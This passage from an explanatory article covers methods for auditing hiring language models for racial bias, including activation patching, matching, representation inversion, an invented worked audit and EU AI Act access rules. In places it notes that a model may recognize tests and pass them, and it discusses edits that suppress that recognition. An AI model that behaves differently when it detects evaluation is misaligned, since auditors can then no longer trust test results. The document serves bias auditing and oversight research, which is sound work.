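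An auditor can adapt this test by asking the edited model both "Should we interview this applicant?" and "Should we reject this applicant?" If the edit lowers the model's assessment of the applicant, "yes" should become less likely for the first question and more likely for the second. If the edit only makes "no" more likely regardless of the question, "yes" will become less likely for both.

### Patching from a naturally written prompt

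The auditor can avoid many of these problems by combining the methods. In one design, the auditor starts with a complete, plausible résumé for the second applicant, runs the model on it, and patches the resulting activation into the first applicant's run. The edit then has a natural size. Patching the whole activation also avoids the risk of choosing the wrong direction, and Liu and Chen found no suspect successes among such patches when they applied their clamping test to ordinary models.

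But a whole activation carries everything that differs between the two texts, including class and wording, so replacing it still changes several things at once. The replacement can also fail to reproduce the effect. In Shih and colleagues' experiments, replacing the final token's activation at one layer had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it there and at every later layer. This may be because later layers can still get information about the original prompt from earlier tokens. Patching more layers reproduces more of the effect but makes it harder to tell where the effect arises.

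Instead of rewriting the first résumé, an auditor can use matching, which looks for an existing text that resembles the original but differs in the chosen trait. When Toker and colleagues tested matching, comparing texts by their representations in a model fine-tuned for the task gave the best overall estimates of the known effects, although the estimates still left much room for improvement. Using a real résumé avoids the risk of a botched edit, but the two applicants may differ in ways that the matching misses.

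### Several cues and one direction

Another design tests whether different cues change the same internal representation. The auditor finds a direction r from one cue, such as stated race, and computes for each of the others

shift = average of [(activation with Black cue − activation with White cue) · r] / (r · r).

A shift of 1 means that the cue moves activations as far along r as stating the race does. Suppose the shifts are 0.8 for names, 0.6 for colleges and 0.1 for dialect. Names and colleges then share some of the effect that stated race has on activations, while dialect shares little. The auditor still has to patch along r in the name and college prompts, because a cue can move a representation that later layers do not use.

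This design makes it less likely that the result comes from the wording of any one cue or from associations that only one cue has. It doesn't rule out associations that all the cues share. If names, colleges and stated race all suggest a poorer applicant, r may still encode class. A small shift for dialect is also ambiguous, since the model may represent race along a different direction in those prompts.

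### Turning an activation edit back into text

The auditor can also convert an edited activation into text and read what the edit changed. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, did this with short biographies. They call edits of this kind representation surgery. An encoder turns the biography into a single vector, the researchers edit the gender information in it, and an inverter trained to reconstruct text from vectors writes out the result:

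new text = inverter(edit(encoder(original text))).

The inverter makes a first guess, encodes the guess, compares it with the target vector, and revises the text over 20 rounds.

After an edit toward "male", human readers judged 82% of women's biographies to be about men, compared with 3% before. An edit meant to erase gender also raised the share judged to be about men, from 11% to 66%, and readers found the gender unclear in only 8%. Erasing an attribute can therefore, in effect, give everyone one group's value, as projection did in the earlier numerical example.

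In the new texts, the edits also changed details other than gender. Edits toward "male" made "developer" and "managers" more frequent and "classrooms" less frequent. Edits toward "female" often replaced a doctor's "Dr." with "Ms". One strong edit turned a male Florida lawyer with a varied practice into a woman who handles family law and child custody. If an auditor used such an edit in a hiring test, part of its effect could come from the implied change of profession.

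The inverter may have introduced some of these changes. It sometimes alters numbers, places and phrasing, so Avitan and colleagues compared the edited texts with biographies that went through the inverter unedited. A profession classifier was 86.4% accurate when trained on the original biographies and 81.5% when trained on the reconstructed ones, so reconstruction loses some information. The comparison accounts for changes the inverter makes to every text, but it can't rule out that the inverter, having learned from real biographies, adds stereotyped details whenever a vector looks female.

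To measure how much the extra details matter, the auditor can give the audited model the original biography, a version with only the name and pronouns changed, and the inverter's version. Because all three are ordinary text, off-manifold activations are much less of a concern. However, the inverter's version still changes several things at once, and the inverter adds errors of its own. The auditor would also need to adapt the method for a large model, because Avitan and colleagues worked with one vector for each text of up to 64 tokens, while a language model has a separate activation for every token at every layer.

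### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor has the weights of a hiring model and 900 applications with White names. The auditor runs each application again with a Black name, and once more with another White name as a paraphrase baseline. The auditor also has a race subspace, which was found from separate prompts that state each person's race, without using hiring decisions. The results below are invented and are averages over all the applications.

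| Text | Activation edit | Log-odds of "yes" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.40 | |
| Black name | None | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| Another White name | None | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| Original | Race part from the Black-name run | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| Original | Race part from the other White-name run | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| Original | Whole activation from the Black-name run | 0.18 | −0.22 |
| Original | 99 random edits of the same length | 0.38 to 0.42 | −0.02 to +0.02 |
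| Black name | Race part from the original run | 0.27 | −0.13 |

The auditor starts with the decisions. The model selects 540 applicants for interviews under their original names and 484 under Black names. Changing to a Black name alters 144 decisions, with 100 applicants losing an interview and 44 gaining one, for a net loss of 56. Changing to another White name also alters 144 decisions, but 75 applicants lose an interview and 69 gain one, for a net loss of 6. The flip rate is 16% in both cases, so an auditor who looked only at flip rates would find no difference between the two changes. The net losses differ by 50 interviews, or 5.6 percentage points.

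The log-odds confirm that chance is an unlikely explanation. After subtracting the baseline, the average shift is −0.24 − (−0.03) = −0.21. If this difference has a standard deviation of 1.2 across applications, then

standard error = 1.2 / √900 = 0.04, and z = −0.21 / 0.04 = −5.25.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.29 to −0.13.

The patch changes the log-odds by −0.12. None of the 99 random edits has an effect that large, which gives a p-value of 1/100. Patching in the race part from the other White-name run changes almost nothing, so the effect doesn't come from swapping in just any other name. After subtracting that small change, the mediated effect is −0.11, about half of the total effect of −0.21. The reverse test gives a similar result, since restoring the original race part under the Black name raises the log-odds by 0.11, from 0.16 to 0.27. If most of the patch's effect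 also survives when the auditor clamps the later layers to their natural ranges, a hidden pathway is less likely, though the clamping test can miss some.

The whole-activation patch reproduces nearly all of the name's effect, so most of the relevant information is present at that layer and token. About half of that information lies outside the race subspace. That half could be about class, a part of the race representation that the subspace missed, or something about the names as words. The auditor should try a class direction next.

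A Black name lowers an applicant's interview rate by about 5.6 percentage points, beyond the effect of switching between White names. About half of the shift in log-odds passes through a representation that stated race also changes, so the names' wording is unlikely to explain that half. The auditor doesn't yet know what carries the rest. A developer who fixed the subspace at its White-name value should expect a gap of −0.13 to remain, so this repair would not be enough on its own.

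### What access each design needs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should get more than a model's answers. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, and white-box access gives full use of the weights and activations. Every activation test described here can be done with "de facto" white-box access, which lets the auditor run any procedure on the model but not copy its weights.

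| Access | Designs the auditor can run | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Prompt pairs, paraphrase baselines, flip rates | Small shifts in probability take many samples to detect |
| Token probabilities | Signed log-odds tests, Jensen-Shannon divergence | No evidence about internal paths |
| Full or de facto white-box | Probes, patching, steering, clamping, tests across cues, conversion back to text | The auditor must validate each edit |

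An outsider can therefore find a gap through an ordinary interface but can't show which representation carries it. As a simple baseline, Yang and colleagues also added an irrelevant sentence to each prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." Such a sentence is easier to write than matched paraphrases, but it doesn't match the size or position of the targeted edit.

Casper and colleagues argue that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, rejects this in *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024). She argues that an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and that whoever fixes the problem should find its cause. In her view, a system's underlying reasoning doesn't matter if it consistently passes a good set of tests. She also prefers records of how a system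 treated real people to artificial inputs.

O'Neil's position is persuasive for harm that has already happened but weaker for behavior that nobody has observed yet. "Consistently" covers only the inputs tested so far, and a model that recognizes tests may pass them all. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly on the grounds that the results are sure to match the system's behavior in practice. That also assumes the model can't tell an audit from ordinary use.

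The European Commission can now demand much deeper access. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access it requests can include model weights and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", which would cover patching and steering. The regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

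The Commission may request as much access as the provider's employees have, and may require the provider to stop logging the Commission's use of the model. Logs could reveal the test cases, and Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test cases can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model only to check the provider's compliance when the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts, but the article does not give researchers or rejected applicants a right of access on their own. Investigating a racial gap in one employer's screening tool would not obviously fall under either purpose.

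### Choosing by purpose

To find discrimination in a deployed hiring system, the auditor should start by running prompt pairs through that system with the employer's real instructions. The pairs should use several realistic cues, with a baseline for each. The auditor should also compare selection rates in the real applicant pool, since name swaps can't reveal disparate impact. An activation intervention isn't necessary, and the auditor should never use a null result from one to dismiss a gap that real users experience.

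An auditor needs both methods to explain a mechanism. The auditor should first establish a prompt effect that exceeds its baseline, then patch in activations from natural prompts and test whether the same direction works for other cues. To claim that the model acts on race, the auditor needs to show that the mediated effect is larger than those of random and class directions, and that later layers process the edit normally. An auditor who has only steered the model can safely claim only that the direction can control the answer.

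A test that closely resembles deployment is the most important evidence for predicting how a model will behave there. An activation edit that suppresses the model's recognition of the test is a useful addition, because it can reveal that good results depend on that recognition. Because the edited model is not the deployed one, a change in results is a reason for concern, but its size does not predict how the deployed model will behave.

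Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods. The auditor should publish:

- the question, the effect estimated, and, for a mediated effect, which text stayed fixed
- the model version, system prompt, sampling settings and level of access
- every cue tested, including those that showed no gap, and how often the model recognized each one
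- sample prompt pairs, the size of the edits, and who or what wrote them
- the layer, tokens and examples behind each direction, and whether decisions helped to select it
- the length of each activation edit relative to the natural difference between groups
- signed and unsigned changes for each cue, with confidence intervals and selection rates for both groups
- results for the paraphrases and for every random direction
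- checks for completeness, side effects and unnatural activity in later layers
- all the layers and strengths tried, and any correction for multiple tests
- any signs that the model recognized the test or noticed the edit
- the random seeds and hardware, since some of Liu and Chen's detector scores changed by up to 0.21 when they ran the same code on a different graphics processor
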